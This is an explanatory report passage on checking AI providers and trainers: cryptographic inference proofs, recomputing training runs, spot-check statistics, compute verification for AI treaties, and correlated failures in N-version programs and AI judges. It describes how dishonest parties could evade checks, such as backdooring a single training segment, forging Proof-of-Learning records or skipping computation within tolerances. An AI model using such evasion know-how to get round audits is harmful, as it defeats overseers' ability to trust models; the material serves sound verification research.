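| Preparing the weights, once per model | 5.4 hours |
| Running the model in whole-number arithmetic | 13.5 hours |
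| Committing to all chunks and proving five | 21 minutes |
| Checking the proof, without the weights | 46 seconds |

The run used ordinary processors and had room for only eight tokens. If a single chunk between the two ends was wrong, the chance of selecting it was 3 in 161, or 1.9 percent. The customer would need 37 independent checks to have an even chance of catching a provider that falsified one chunk every time. A provider that replaced every layer with a smaller model's would be much easier to catch, because checking nearly any chunk would expose it.

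Full proofs have since become much faster. In November 2026, Solberg reported in *Sable* that proving all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and the verifier needed 19 seconds on one processor core.

These proofs apply to a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results depend on the order of addition. That version does not always choose the same tokens as the original. Solberg's version matched the usual 16-bit model at 86.3 percent of positions in a test text, and Lim and Yong's version of TinyLlama matched a 32-bit version at about 85 percent. A provider that wants to prove its answers must therefore generate them with the whole-number version, and the customer needs to know how good that version is.

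### Who needs the weights

| Method | What the provider supplies | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Seed and method of choosing tokens | The full weights |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | Fingerprints of internal values | The full weights |
| EigenAI | Signed record of the request, answer and set-up | The full weights and the same type of GPU |
| Cryptographic proof | A proof for each answer | A commitment to the weights |

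The first three methods suit models with public weights and companies checking their own servers. If a company keeps its weights secret, its customers cannot use these methods without a trusted third party that has a copy of the weights.

Customers can also compare many answers statistically. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a test that needs no help from the provider. With about ten answers per prompt, it detected a typical alteration 77.4 percent of the time. But to identify the model, the customer needs answers from a trusted copy. If the model is secret, the customer can only compare the service's answers with its past ones, which may reveal a change but cannot show whether the service started with the promised model.

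Cryptographic proofs avoid this problem only if they reveal nothing about the weights. Lim and Yong's proofs do reveal information about them, and so do Solberg's. Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and Solberg reports that it has proved answers from a model with about 400 billion weights. However, it checks only one token per proof by default, and it does not check random sampling. According to Song, its proofs take 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as an ordinary eight-GPU server takes to read the text.

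Two other systems combine proofs with a tolerance, so the provider can keep its normal floating-point software. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the provider prove how far its logits were from those of the full-precision model on randomly chosen requests. The auditor looks for a pattern over many requests, as with Token-DiFR, but unlike with Token-DiFR, does not need the weights.

Song's FlashProve-Next checks random pieces of the original calculation and allows each a small rounding error. It hides the model's weights, but at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every answer and still pass. Reducing the share it could skip to 10 percent would require proving 2,073 pieces instead of 315.

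## Checking another party's training run by repeating parts of it

A verifier can check one of a model's answers without looking at any other. Training is harder to check because each step builds on the last, so an early difference affects every later step. A client who pays a company to train a model receives only the finished weights. The company might have stopped early, changed the data or added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that particular inputs trigger.

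Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and an honest repeat could still end with different weights. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type matched, but the weights from different types moved further apart as training went on. Less precise number formats are more sensitive to changes in hardware setup. *CertiSum* reports that splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many predicted tokens in a 4-bit format as in BF16.

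### Searching for the first difference

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how to settle a dispute between two trainers without repeating the run. A client gives both trainers the same job. If their final weights differ, a referee with little computing power works out which trainer is wrong. The client can be the referee.

Each trainer commits to its saved states by sending a fingerprint of each state, a short code calculated from all the numbers in that state. Different states practically never have the same fingerprint, so a trainer cannot swap in another state later.

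The two runs start from the same weights and end with different ones, so they diverge somewhere. In a run of a million steps, the referee can first compare the fingerprints at step 500,000. If they match, the referee searches the second half next; if not, the first half. Each comparison halves the remaining stretch, and 2²⁰ is slightly over a million, so 20 comparisons are enough to narrow the search to a single step where the runs diverge.

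This halving search comes from earlier work by Canetti and colleagues on ordinary computer programs. Verde compares up to about 100 fingerprints in each round, so it needs fewer rounds. The trainers save only some states during training, because fingerprinting takes time. For a model with 8 billion weights, one fingerprint took about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip, so a million would take about 174 days. In a dispute, the trainers repeat the stretch of training where they disagree and save more states within it.

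| States saved per round | Rounds for a million steps | Share of the run each trainer repeats | Storage for 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | under 6 percent | a few hundred gigabytes |
| 100 | 3 | under 1.1 percent | a few terabytes |

Once the referee has found the step, the trainers send a fingerprint for every operation in it, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ and asks for the details:

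- If the trainers describe different operations, the referee checks which one the client's model calls for.
- If the inputs differ, the referee traces them back to the saved state or to an earlier operation on which both trainers agreed.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee repeats the operation.

Only the last case requires doing any of the model's arithmetic, and it takes about a hundredth of the computing for the whole step. A trainer cannot change its account between the two searches, because the fingerprint of each saved state is calculated from the fingerprints of all the operations that led to it.

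Majority voting fails when most of the machines are wrong, but this method needs only one honest trainer. If every trainer is dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong result, and if they all return the same one, there is no dispute to settle. Arun and colleagues warn that trainers might collude or suffer related faults, for example because they rent the same data centre. The trainers must also all use the same reproducible software, so an error in it would affect all of them.

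### What bit-identical training costs

The search treats any difference as an error, so honest trainers with different GPUs must produce bit-identical results. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps to ensure this. In a matrix multiplication, it lets the GPU calculate different entries of the result in parallel but adds the products for each entry one after another. On an A100, training a Llama model with about a billion weights took 67 percent longer with RepOps than with standard software. Training the much smaller DistilBERT, which gives the GPU less work to do in parallel, took 312 percent longer. This version of RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers and on one GPU at a time.

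Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the same company, Gensyn, later extended RepOps to a cluster of 48 H100 GPUs. They used it to train OPEN-1B, which has 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps over 27.8 days. Although the run used 8-bit arithmetic to save time, standard software in BF16 would have been 5.2 times as fast, or about 6.7 times as fast if the comparison includes the roughly six seconds per step that RepOps training spent on fingerprints.

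An auditor can replay a step of this run on one machine, which does each GPU's share of the work in turn and combines the gradients in the same order as the cluster did. Donaghy and colleagues published the full state only every 100 steps, so to check a step in between, an auditor has to start from the last published state before it.

*CertiSum*, which relies on exact sums, suggests that bit-identical training could become much faster. A 4-bit number has so few significant digits that an ordinary 32-bit running total can usually hold the exact sum. For most results, the software quickly checks whether the total is guaranteed to be exact, and it uses exact methods to recalculate any that fail. It skips the check and uses exact methods from the start for operations where the check would rarely succeed. In 200-step training runs of a model with 8 billion weights, AMD and NVIDIA GPUs produced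 the same bits throughout. On AMD GPUs with larger inputs, each step took 12 to 60 percent longer than in ordinary 4-bit training.

### Recording which way the numbers rounded

Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add numbers in its own order. The trainer calculates in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the small differences between GPUs. Some differences remain because two nearly equal numbers can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

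Suppose the trainer and auditor both round their results to whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, the trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. But copying the rounding direction every time would cause new errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both should round to 2, yet an auditor told to round down would get 1. The trainer therefore records "ignore" when its result is close to the rounded value.

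With this method, the three types of GPU produced exactly the same weights in complete training runs of ResNet-50, an image model, and in fine-tuning of GPT-2. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times.

The method's main drawback is the size of its records. Each decision has three possible values, so five decisions fit in one byte. After further compression, each training step produced 18 to 20 megabytes of records for GPT-2, which had 117 million weights, and 91 to 96 megabytes for ResNet-50. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the recorded decisions per step, but the trainer could not tell in advance which ones.

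Each GPT-2 step used only 512 tokens. At the same rate per token, the 400 billion tokens used for OPEN-1B would produce about 15 petabytes of records, and a larger model would produce more. Badash and colleagues criticise both this storage requirement and the slowdown from RepOps. Their simulator could let an auditor repeat a GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor.

Arun and colleagues object that the differences between GPUs are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits. A dishonest trainer could also choose its rounding decisions to favour one outcome. If n decisions are close enough to a rounding boundary, it can choose among up to 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues reply that all of these models come from the agreed data and settings, so the trainer could not use this freedom to insert a backdoor of its choice. They leave open what else the trainer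 might achieve, and they did not test training spread over many GPUs.

Other systems accept small differences instead. *TAO* (2025) narrows a dispute to one operation, using a separate tolerance for each kind of operation. It then settles the dispute with a mathematical limit on rounding error or, if that limit is too loose, a committee vote. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and accepts differences within a limit set by measurement. Neither needs bit-identical arithmetic, but a trainer could hide a change that stays within the tolerance.

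### How many segments to check

A verifier can check parts of a training run without a second trainer. The trainer divides the run into segments and saves the weights at the start and end of each. To check a segment, the verifier loads the starting weights, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the weights saved at the end of the segment.

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about

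1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1 percent of a training run's segments are false and a checker repeats 300 segments chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is false is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. This chance hardly depends on the length of the run, even though 300 checks would repeat 3 percent of a run with 10,000 segments and only 0.03 percent of a run with a million.

The method is far weaker when only a few segments are false:

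| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 percent | 294 |
| 10 | 26 percent | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 3 percent | 9,500 |

The verifier has to repeat nearly the whole run to reliably catch a single false segment. Checking the later segments does not help, because they start from the altered weights and will all pass if the trainer computed them honestly.

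Donaghy and colleagues point out that a backdoor may need only a few training examples, so falsifying one segment can be enough to do harm. In their own run, 300 random checks would have only a 0.4 percent chance of finding a single false step. They therefore want many volunteers to check different steps until they have covered the whole run. Somebody would have to coordinate the volunteers, because if they chose steps at random, they would need on average about 12 times as many replays as there are steps to check them all.

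The trainer also must not know in advance which segments the verifier will choose. *SciCheck* (2026) has the trainer publish a fingerprint of its saved states after each pass through the data. The system draws the segments afterwards, using a random number that did not exist when the fingerprint was published, such as a code from the next block of a public blockchain. The trainer can then delete the states that were not drawn.

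*SciCheck* builds on Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method in which the verifier repeats selected segments of the training run and accepts small differences in the weights. In the original version, the verifier checked the segments where the weights changed most, which a cheating trainer could anticipate. Srivastava and colleagues cite several papers in which researchers forged records that the method would accept, partly by exploiting the tolerance it needs for differences between GPUs.

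### Recomputation in AI agreements

Governments could use similar checks to enforce limits on AI training, at home or under a treaty. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early design. At random times, AI chips would save fingerprints of the weights they held in memory. Developers would keep a transcript of every run, containing its data, settings and saved weights. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask for the matching transcripts. They would then repeat selected segments of those runs on a cluster that both sides trust and that is disconnected from outside networks to protect the developer's secrets.

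The number of chips to inspect follows from the spot-check formula. If a random chip has a probability q of exposing a forbidden run, and inspectors want to catch the run with probability p, they need

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips. Suppose the run takes 10²⁵ operations over 30 days, on chips that each perform 3 × 10¹⁵ per second. It would occupy about 1,290 of the world's chips, which Shavit assumed would number 10 million. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95 percent of those 1,290 would save at least one during the run, so q is about 0.00012. A 90 percent chance of catching the run then requires about 19,000 inspections a month. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could manage this, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

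Checking the transcripts is an unsolved problem. For example, a developer could claim that a saved set of weights was the random starting point of a run that had barely begun. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from weights produced by a known random number generator, and having developers commit to their data and settings beforehand. But in some forms of reinforcement learning, the model's own behaviour generates the training data, so nobody can commit to it in advance. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated such checks as needing research and development.

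In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine partial recomputation with other evidence. They describe six layers of verification, any of which could in principle work alone: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure quantities such as electrical power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They warn that verification could leak secrets or concentrate power.

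Rival states may not agree on a chip that both trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes having each side supply its own machines for the recomputation and comparing the results. Network taps would record what went in and out of the data centre, and inspectors would later challenge a random part of that record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for the recording device.

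Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies for such checks have yet to be built or stress-tested. The largest working example of exactly repeatable training in this report is OPEN-1B, whose developers wanted auditors to succeed. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, its training took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, about 2,500 times fewer than the run in Shavit's example. Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace recomputation. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that such proofs can work for the largest models, but *OVIG* describes current systems as too resource-intensive for routine use in large-scale training.

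### Computing that nobody declares

Repeating a declared training run can confirm that it produced the declared model, but it cannot reveal an undeclared run, whether on other chips in the same data centre or in a hidden data centre.

For known data centres, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes adding up all the declared work and comparing it with what the chips could have done in that time. If little capacity is left over, there was no room for a large secret run. The total is hard to get right because training can involve recalculating values to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors who accept recalculation as the reason for the extra operations without checking could miss a secret run half the size of the declared one.

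Power measurements offer a separate check. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that its test catches most long training runs within a day, even when the operator tries to disguise them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements from an NVIDIA H200 that ran short periods of training hidden among declared work for users. Results from one GPU may not carry over to a data centre running many different jobs.

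Finding hidden data centres requires other methods. Shavit proposed a register of chip owners, which is feasible because few factories can make advanced chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house them for only 15 percent. The search becomes intractable as it extends to smaller data centres, because they look like ordinary buildings. If countries controlled all new chips, they would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began.

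*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which defends Cankaya's design, argues that a state that breaks an agreement will want to keep this secret, so verification is good enough if it is very likely to catch any cheating large enough to matter. This standard is reasonable for a limit on the amount of computing, since a small secret run breaks such a limit only slightly. It suits rules about training data less well, because a few forbidden examples in a single segment could be enough to insert a backdoor.

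## Do separately written programs fail separately?

An auditor who repeats a training run exactly also repeats any mistake in the training software. Exposing it takes a different program that does the same job. In N-version programming, several teams write their own versions of a program from one specification, without talking to each other, and a majority vote decides between the versions' results. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes, so that the majority is right even when one version is wrong.

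In *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990), Avizienis traces the idea to Lardner's advice that separate human computers should use different methods. He began developing it at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in 1975. Under the UCLA rules, teams may not contact each other, and a coordinating team answers their questions in writing. A project can also require different algorithms, programming languages or tools. NASA used a similar idea in the Shuttle's separately written backup software, but without a vote between the programs.

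Airbus uses separately written software in the flight controls of several aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted the contact between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report both decisions in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). They found no public evidence that could settle whether a company would get more reliability by spending the same money on a single version.

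Early estimates of the benefit of voting assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program received up to 100 radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the answers to decide whether to launch an interceptor. It returned 241 yes-or-no values: a 15-by-15 table, a list of 15, and the launch decision.

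Other researchers had already used the problem in a smaller experiment, which exposed ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove these ambiguities. The earlier programs had also seemed to disagree when they had only calculated the same quantity in a different order and rounded differently, so Knight and Leveson gave all 27 students the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision.

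Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a single shared set might have removed the same common mistake from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

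Six programs never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, which is still less than 1 percent. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together:

| Programs that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

### How many joint failures chance would produce

Even independent programs sometimes fail on the same input by chance. If program 1 fails with probability p₁, program 2 with probability p₂ and so on, the chance that none of them fails on a given input is

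P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The chance that exactly one program fails, P₁, is the sum of 27 terms, one for each program failing while the others work. If P₀ is the chance that none fail, the chance that at least two fail is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates from the experiment, this formula predicts about 127 joint failures per million inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

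To judge whether 1,255 could be a chance excess over 127, Knight and Leveson calculated

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where K is the number of joint failures and n is the number of inputs. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation, which is about 11 here. They got a z of 100.51, so the result was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level. The formula relies on an approximation that works poorly for very rare events, but The Shape of Code points out that this does not matter with a gap so large.

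One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on 936. If their failures were independent, both would be expected to fail on about 0.3 inputs (323 × 936 / 1,000,000). Both failed on 323, because the California program failed on every input that the Virginia program failed on.

### Why different people made matching mistakes

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half appeared in two or more programs. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault occurred at both universities, so having the same teachers or conversations between students could not explain them.

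One shared fault was in the check for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 degrees, with the other two points on the same side, or 180 degrees, with them on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

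Four students made another mistake by comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is valid in exact arithmetic, but angles of 0.1 and 0.2 degrees have cosines of about 0.9999985 and 0.9999939. A comparison that ignores differences smaller than 0.00001 would treat these angles as equal. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but joint failures on only eight inputs.

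Programs can also fail together because of different mistakes. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently unrelated errors caused joint failures, because certain unusual inputs make several parts of the calculation difficult.

A theoretical analysis by Eckhardt and Lee, which Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, summarises, shows why this should be expected. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that each program has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input, and that no program fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 0.1 percent of all inputs. Independence would predict that two programs fail together on one input in a million. But both face the same hard inputs, so the actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. In general, if θ is the chance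 that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input,

chance that two programs fail together = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Even if programmers work in complete isolation, programs written using the same methods fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller later showed that if the teams' methods make different inputs hard, joint failures could be rarer than if the programs failed independently.

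Bishop describes a further cause, called error masking. Suppose a program answers yes if any of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition goes unnoticed whenever another condition is true. If the other conditions are all false for only one input in ten, every version's mistakes become visible on the same tenth of inputs. Two versions whose internal errors are independent then fail together ten times as often as they would if their visible failures were independent. The anti-missile program contains many such steps, and Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case.

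### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis argued that N-version programming is a rigorous development process and that Knight and Leveson had tested only their own "casual programming process and their classroom programmers". He also thought it was too early to draw numerical conclusions while the method was still developing.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were better than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published. Their average program failed on 0.07 percent of inputs, compared with 27 percent in one UCLA study, though the UCLA tests may have been deliberately difficult. They had also kept the students apart and answered questions by email, much as the UCLA rules required.

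UCLA researchers later studied six programs, found very few identical faults, and presented this as a different result from Knight and Leveson's. Knight and Leveson replied that the study had not tested whether the programs failed independently, and that different faults can also make programs fail together. They added that the UCLA specification, which ran to 64 pages compared with six for their own, prescribed many of the algorithms and left the teams little room to differ.

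Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected that a vote gives a wrong result only if the faulty versions return the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson had counted a vote as failed whenever most versions were wrong in any way. They repeated the vote separately on each of the 241 yes-or-no values, where wrong answers always match, and got the same results.

The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA study of 20 programs, which also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. But the critics were right that the development process matters. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment with stricter rules and more testing, in which no fault occurred in more than two of the 12 programs. After the first round of acceptance tests, voting among three programs made failures about 13 times rarer on average. After the second round, 11 of the 12 programs had no known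 faults. Bishop attributes the improvement largely to better programs with fewer faults in common.

Knight and Leveson concluded less than some of their critics suggested. They wrote that independence did not hold for this problem, so reliability estimates that assume it may be too optimistic, but they did not write that voting was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from Knight and Leveson's data that voting in threes reduced the average failure rate from about 698 to 37 per million inputs, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been roughly 640-fold.

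The benefit is hard to predict for a new project. In the NASA data, having three programs vote made failures between 2 and 64 times rarer, depending on which sensor failures the researchers simulated. The gain was smallest under the conditions where single programs were most reliable.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

N-version programming has remained rare because writing a program several times is expensive, but AI systems now write programs cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each model for three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 random tests. Most of the other 21 produced no usable program.

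Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million inputs and applied the 1986 statistical test:

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures expected by chance | about 127 | about 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| z | 100.51 | 29.20 |
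| Mean failures of a single program | about 698 | 387 |
| Mean failures of three programs voting | about 37 | 131 |

The agents produced many more perfect programs, but their failures were still far from independent. There were 429 joint failures, compared with 115 expected by chance. This comparison understates the dependence, because the worst program failed so often that chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115. Among the Rust programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with about five expected.

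Using a different language or agent system did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems.

### Why voting still helped

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. In 11,844 of these groups, the majority was right on all one million inputs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group.

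These figures are compatible with strong dependence because voting removes every failure that only one program makes. The published counts are exactly what would result if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two programs failed together on ten others. In that case, 5,406 groups include at least two of the 18 and get the 419 inputs wrong, another 46 contain the pair that shared the ten failures, and the remaining 11,844 have no failures.

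Most of the improvement came from removing failures that no other program shared. These averaged about 230 per program, largely because of the worst program, and voting removed them all. Failures on inputs where more than one program failed averaged about 158 per program, and voting reduced them only to 131. Voting does little against a mistake that more than a third of the programs make. On average, a randomly chosen program failed on 37.5 percent of these 419 inputs, and a random group of three still failed on 31 percent.

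It did better in 1986, even though the students' programs were worse on average. Their failures came from many different faults, and Bishop reports that no single fault occurred in more than four of the 27 programs.

A system that can stop safely does not need a majority vote. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control traffic around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if their results differed. With the 2026 programs, both programs in a random pair would have been wrong on the 419 inputs in 14 percent of cases, less than half the rate for a vote among three. When only one was wrong, the disagreement would have revealed the error, but the system would have had to stop.

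### Hard problems and unclear specifications

The 419 shared failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three points. For example, a circle of radius 4 around (4, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 8.5. If the given radius is 5, the points fit, but a program that checks the circumcircle reports that they do not. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

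Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle conditions look hard rather than ambiguous, since using the circumcircle gives a wrong answer to the question in the specification. Either clearer wording or a better knowledge of geometry might have prevented the mistake.

Other failures came from a real ambiguity in the specification. Two conditions compare an angle with a threshold close to 180 degrees. A programmer can measure the angle inside the corner or the one outside it, which together make 360 degrees. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic. But the comparison function's tolerance grows with the size of the numbers, so it is slightly larger for the outside angle, and the methods can give different answers when the angle is very close to the threshold. The reference program used one method and some of Gemini's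 programs used the other, and the specification arguably allowed both.

Ambiguous specifications caused more trouble in some earlier experiments. Bishop describes a German reactor-protection project in which 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After testing, 18 faults remained, and ten of those came from the specification. In another project, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote three programs for a reactor-protection system. All the faults found in testing came from gaps or ambiguities in the requirements. Because the teams interpreted the text differently, five of these faults occurred in only one program, and two were shared by two programs.

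An unclear specification can also make the programs disagree, which shows the developers where to clarify it. If the specification is clear but wrong, every careful team will follow it, so comparing their programs won't reveal the mistake.

### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

The 1986 specification is a single problem, and each coding agent attempted it only once per language. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues used 224 programming-contest problems instead. Twelve models wrote solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust in response to three prompts: a plain request, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one that asked for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs per problem for every combination of language and prompt.

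The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem. To measure dependence, they counted the tests that both programs in a pair failed, then scored the pair by how many standard deviations that count was from the number expected by chance. For example, if each program fails three of ten tests, the expected number of shared failures is 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9. If both fail the same three, the count is three standard deviations above this, so the pair scores 3. Independent programs would average zero.

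The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs, and 66 percent of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average rose to 3.39. The calculation treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the score reflects difficult tests rather than identical mistakes. But voting helps less when programs fail together on difficult inputs, whatever the reason for the failures.

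The choice of model mattered most. On ordinary inputs, pairs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs from different models, and on edge cases the gap was 0.78. Changing the language had a moderate effect, and changing the prompt, even to request something unconventional, had almost none.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the improvement expected from independent failures voting actually delivered:

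| Group of three programs | Share of the possible improvement achieved |
|---|---|
| Same model | 27 percent |
| Different models | 44 percent |
| Same language | 37 percent |
| Different languages | 44 percent |
| Same prompt | 41 percent |
| Different prompts | 44 percent |

Overall, the share of problems solved perfectly rose from 88 percent for a single program to 90 percent with three programs and 91 percent with five. If the failures had been independent, five programs would have reached roughly 95 percent.

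Some combinations did better. Programs by GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, with an average score of 0.80, and groups of three that mixed these two models achieved 59 percent of the possible improvement. Stronger models generally shared fewer failures with other models, but programs by the same strong model still tended to fail together. The study did not include the largest models available, so its results don't show how far this trend continues.

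The researchers examined about 650 of the failed programs by hand to see why they failed. For one problem, most of the 34 faulty programs made the same mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Even so, the 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. For another problem, 254 programs were too slow on large inputs, and four of the twelve models had written 209 of them.

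Mixing models also adds weaker programs to the vote. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, solved 97 percent of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98 percent. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the best single model before paying for several versions.

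## Using copies of an AI model to check its answers

AI models now mark exam answers, choose between replies and review code, partly because people are slow and expensive at this work. Developers call a model that does this a judge. Judges can fail together, much as the coding agents did when they all wrote programs from one specification. What a second run can reveal depends on what changes between the runs:

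- An exact repeat uses the same weights, prompt, random numbers and order of addition. A mismatch exposes a hardware fault or a provider that ran something else, and a match shows that the stated program ran. If the model misjudged the question, or if training gave it an aim that its developers did not want, the repeat reproduces that too.
- A fresh sample comes from the same model with new random numbers. It exposes slips that depend on which tokens the random numbers happened to select. A mistake that the model makes almost every time will usually come back.
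- A second opinion comes from a different model. It can also expose mistakes that are peculiar to one model's training, but not those that both models make.

### Five judges with half their errors in common

Suppose five judges each give a wrong yes-or-no verdict 10 percent of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them err is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

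or 0.86 percent. Now suppose that half of each judge's errors are common to all five. As with identical computers, voting cannot correct these. In 5 percent of cases, all five judges are wrong together. In the other 95 percent, each errs separately with probability 0.053, which keeps its total at 10 percent, and a majority errs in about 0.13 percent of those cases. The vote is then wrong about 5.1 percent of the time, roughly half as often as a single judge.

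Shared errors matter even more for unanimous verdicts. If half the errors were shared, about 6.5 percent of unanimous verdicts would be wrong, compared with less than 0.002 percent if all errors were independent.

### Asking the same model again

The simplest way to use fresh samples is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer, which researchers call self-consistency. In an early test, this raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on school maths problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent with 40 samples, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The method can work even if the model is usually wrong. If 30 percent of samples give the right answer and the rest are scattered over ten wrong ones, the right answer is still the most common. But if 40 percent give the same wrong answer, taking more samples makes the method more likely to choose that answer.

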